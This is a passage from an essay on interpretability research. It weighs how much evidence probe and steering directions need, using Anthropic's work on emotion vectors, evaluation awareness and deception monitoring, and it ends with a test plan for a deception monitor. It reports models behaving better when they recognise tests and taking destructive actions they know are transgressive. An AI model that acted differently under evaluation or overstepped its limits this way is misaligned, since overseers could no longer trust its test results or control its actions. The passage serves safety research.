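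They also ran a pilot study of how often claims in interpretability papers go beyond the evidence. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, read 50 papers and gave each of 186 claims two levels, one for the method and one for the wording. Words such as "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 percent) were worded at a higher level than their method. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. An example of a two-level gap is a paper that reports a successful probe by saying that the model "encodes" a concept.

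These numbers measure possible misreadings, and Joshi and colleagues stress that they do not show that the papers' findings are unreliable. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something. When the team stopped counting 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0 percent. Seven language models classified the claims independently and agreed moderately on the wording, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "About half" is therefore a fair summary, but the exact share depends on how one reads a few common verbs.

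### Is success on well-chosen tasks enough?

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues think researchers should start from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task, which is a task on current models that measures progress towards that goal. A method should be judged by how well it does on the task, whether or not anyone fully understands why it works.

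Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the recognition that one is being tested), the rate rose to about 8 percent. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough.

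Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet example, subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from recognising the tests, or it may have made the model less careful whether or not it recognised them. The rate of misbehaviour would rise in both cases, but only in the first would Anthropic learn how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

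Google DeepMind's team anticipates part of this objection. It says that ruling out side effects of the intervention is a core difficulty in work on evaluation awareness. It also warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on different data. The team counts predictions about a mechanism as proxy tasks too, so its approach does not exclude explanation. A forum review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, still sees a central gap in the team's post, which does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

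Joshi and colleagues have the better argument about which tests to choose. Trying different data is good advice, but it helps only if the rival explanations predict different results on the new data. Once researchers choose proxy tasks this way, the two positions recommend much the same experiments for monitoring and control, though they still differ over explanation. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader worried that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from the curiosity that often leads to deep discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. That dispute is about how to spend research time, and it doesn't affect what evidence an explanation needs.

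### How laboratories have tested their directions

Anthropic's work on emotions includes an unusually varied set of tests. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the scores.

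They tested the readout in three ways. On a large collection of other documents, each vector scored highest on text that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to 12 prompts that suggested an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user watching the rain with a cup of tea. The third test changed the meaning of a prompt while keeping the wording almost the same, so a probe that only recognised emotional words would have failed. In the prompt, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion scores changed as the number of milligrams went from safe to dangerous.

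To test for causal effects, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between the activities in 4,032 pairs and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Scores on the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and scores on "hostile" at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" as the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with the ratings.

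This is good evidence that readout and effect can go together. It is weaker evidence for the individual names, because much of the pattern could come from a single difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Steering can also have surprising effects on other behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), steering that model with positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering with negative ones reduced them. Nobody could have predicted this from the name "blissful", so a developer has to measure a vector's effect on the behaviour that matters.

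Anthropic has used internal features to monitor for deception. *Section 4b*, from the same digest, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and checked them for sparse autoencoder features linked to deception, reward hacking, distress and evaluation awareness. This can help people find transcripts worth reading, but a feature's label does not show how many deceptive transcripts the system missed.

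Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Under Joshi and colleagues' scheme, a readout alone would show only that one can decode transgression from the activations, not that the model uses that information.

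Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers both probing for evaluation awareness and steering against it, in honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits. The digest's page *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering Mythos Preview against test awareness and related concepts made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This selective pattern suggests that the steering did not simply disrupt the model. But a vector that made the model more compliant could produce the same pattern without affecting its awareness of tests.

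The digest also reports that awareness was detected from the model's internals in about 29 percent of audit scenarios, and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71 percent is a more reliable guide. This follows only if the method misses few cases of awareness. The conclusion about the model's safety therefore depends on a stable readout, even though nobody is steering with the direction.

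One common safeguard is to build the direction from matched prompts and test it on unrelated data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as an ordinary request and as a test, and evaluated the probe on four separate datasets. The paper argues that matching the prompts' style, length and topic makes the probe unlikely to capture something unrelated to the concept.

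*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that matching is enough. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. When the wording stayed the same and only the tasks changed, two difference-in-means directions had a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording changed, the average cosine was 0.37. The directions from different wordings often gave different readouts too, which a low cosine does not guarantee. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when Noël kept the description of a test fixed and varied only the description of ordinary use.

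More examples of the same kind would not fix this. Noël estimated how reliably such scores rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. The test data were also flawed, because a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still achieved a substantial part of the published scores. These results come from small open models and wordings that Noël designed, so the numbers may differ for other models and wordings. But they suggest that anyone who derives a direction from one pair of prompts should repeat the process with other wordings.

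### A test plan for one deception direction

Suppose a company uses a language model to write sales reports for its managers. A researcher has found a deception direction by difference in means, using factual questions that the model was told to answer honestly or dishonestly. The company might want to use this direction to monitor reports, steer the model away from deception, or explain why a particular report was misleading.

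In the plan below, tests in the readout column use the original direction and a fixed threshold. For the next column, the researcher recomputes the direction in each context, using several wordings. Each cell names the uses that require the test, and a dash means that none do.

| Context | Readout | Re-estimated direction | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies about new facts | Starting check | Explanation | Starting check | – |
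| Sales reports written under pressure to please a manager | Monitor, explanation | Explanation | Control, explanation | Explanation |
| Identically worded reports, some true and some deceptive | Monitor, explanation | Explanation | – | – |
| Reports that mislead using only true statements | Monitor, explanation | Explanation | Control | Explanation |
| Stories in which a character lies | Monitor, explanation | Not possible, as no story is deceptive | Control | Explanation |
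| Reports late in a long conversation | Monitor | – | Control | – |

Passing the starting checks is weak evidence, because those checks closely repeat the conditions in which the researcher found the direction. The other rows separate deception from things that often accompany it, such as an instruction to lie, particular words or false sentences. Steering is pointless for the identically worded reports because their text is fixed.

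Monitoring requires only the readout column. A high miss rate or too many false alarms in any row would count against using the monitor in that context, even if its average is good. If the company wants a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent, it needs about 300 honest reports with no alarms to be 95 percent confident, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even then, most alarms may be false if deceptive reports are rare.

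For control, the researcher should choose the steering strength in advance and compare the vector with random vectors of the same length and with a simple instruction to be honest. The claim of control fails in any context where steering leaves deception unchanged, increases it, or makes honest reports worse. The researcher should also count the individual prompts on which deception becomes more likely, because an average can hide them. A poor AUROC doesn't count against the claim unless the company plans to steer only when the score is high, in which case the tests in the readout column also apply. If the company plans to ablate the direction, it should run the control tests with ablation.

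Explanatory claims need the most evidence. Suppose a researcher claims that the model misled a manager because its activations had a high score on the deception direction. The researcher can run the same prompt many times, leaving the score unchanged in half of the runs and setting it to its average for honest reports in the other half. If the share of misleading reports hardly changes, this counts strongly against the claim, although another part of the model may have taken over. If the share falls sharply, the score affected the outcome, but "deception" could still be the wrong name for the direction. The researcher then has to hold the score fixed while varying what else the vector might represent, and check whether the intervention worked by activating a dormant pathway. If directions re-estimated from sales reports give quite different readouts from the original, the evidence may support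 only a narrower name, such as "deception under instruction".

Suppose the direction catches most of the deceptive reports with few false alarms, but also flags 40 percent of the stories. The company could use it as a monitor wherever the model never writes fiction. Suppose also that steering with the direction reduces misleading reports from 30 to 8 percent in every context where the company needs it, without making honest reports or stories worse. The company could then use it for control. But if setting the score on the direction to its honest average only reduces misleading reports from 30 to 29 percent, the company could not say that the model misled its managers because of that score.
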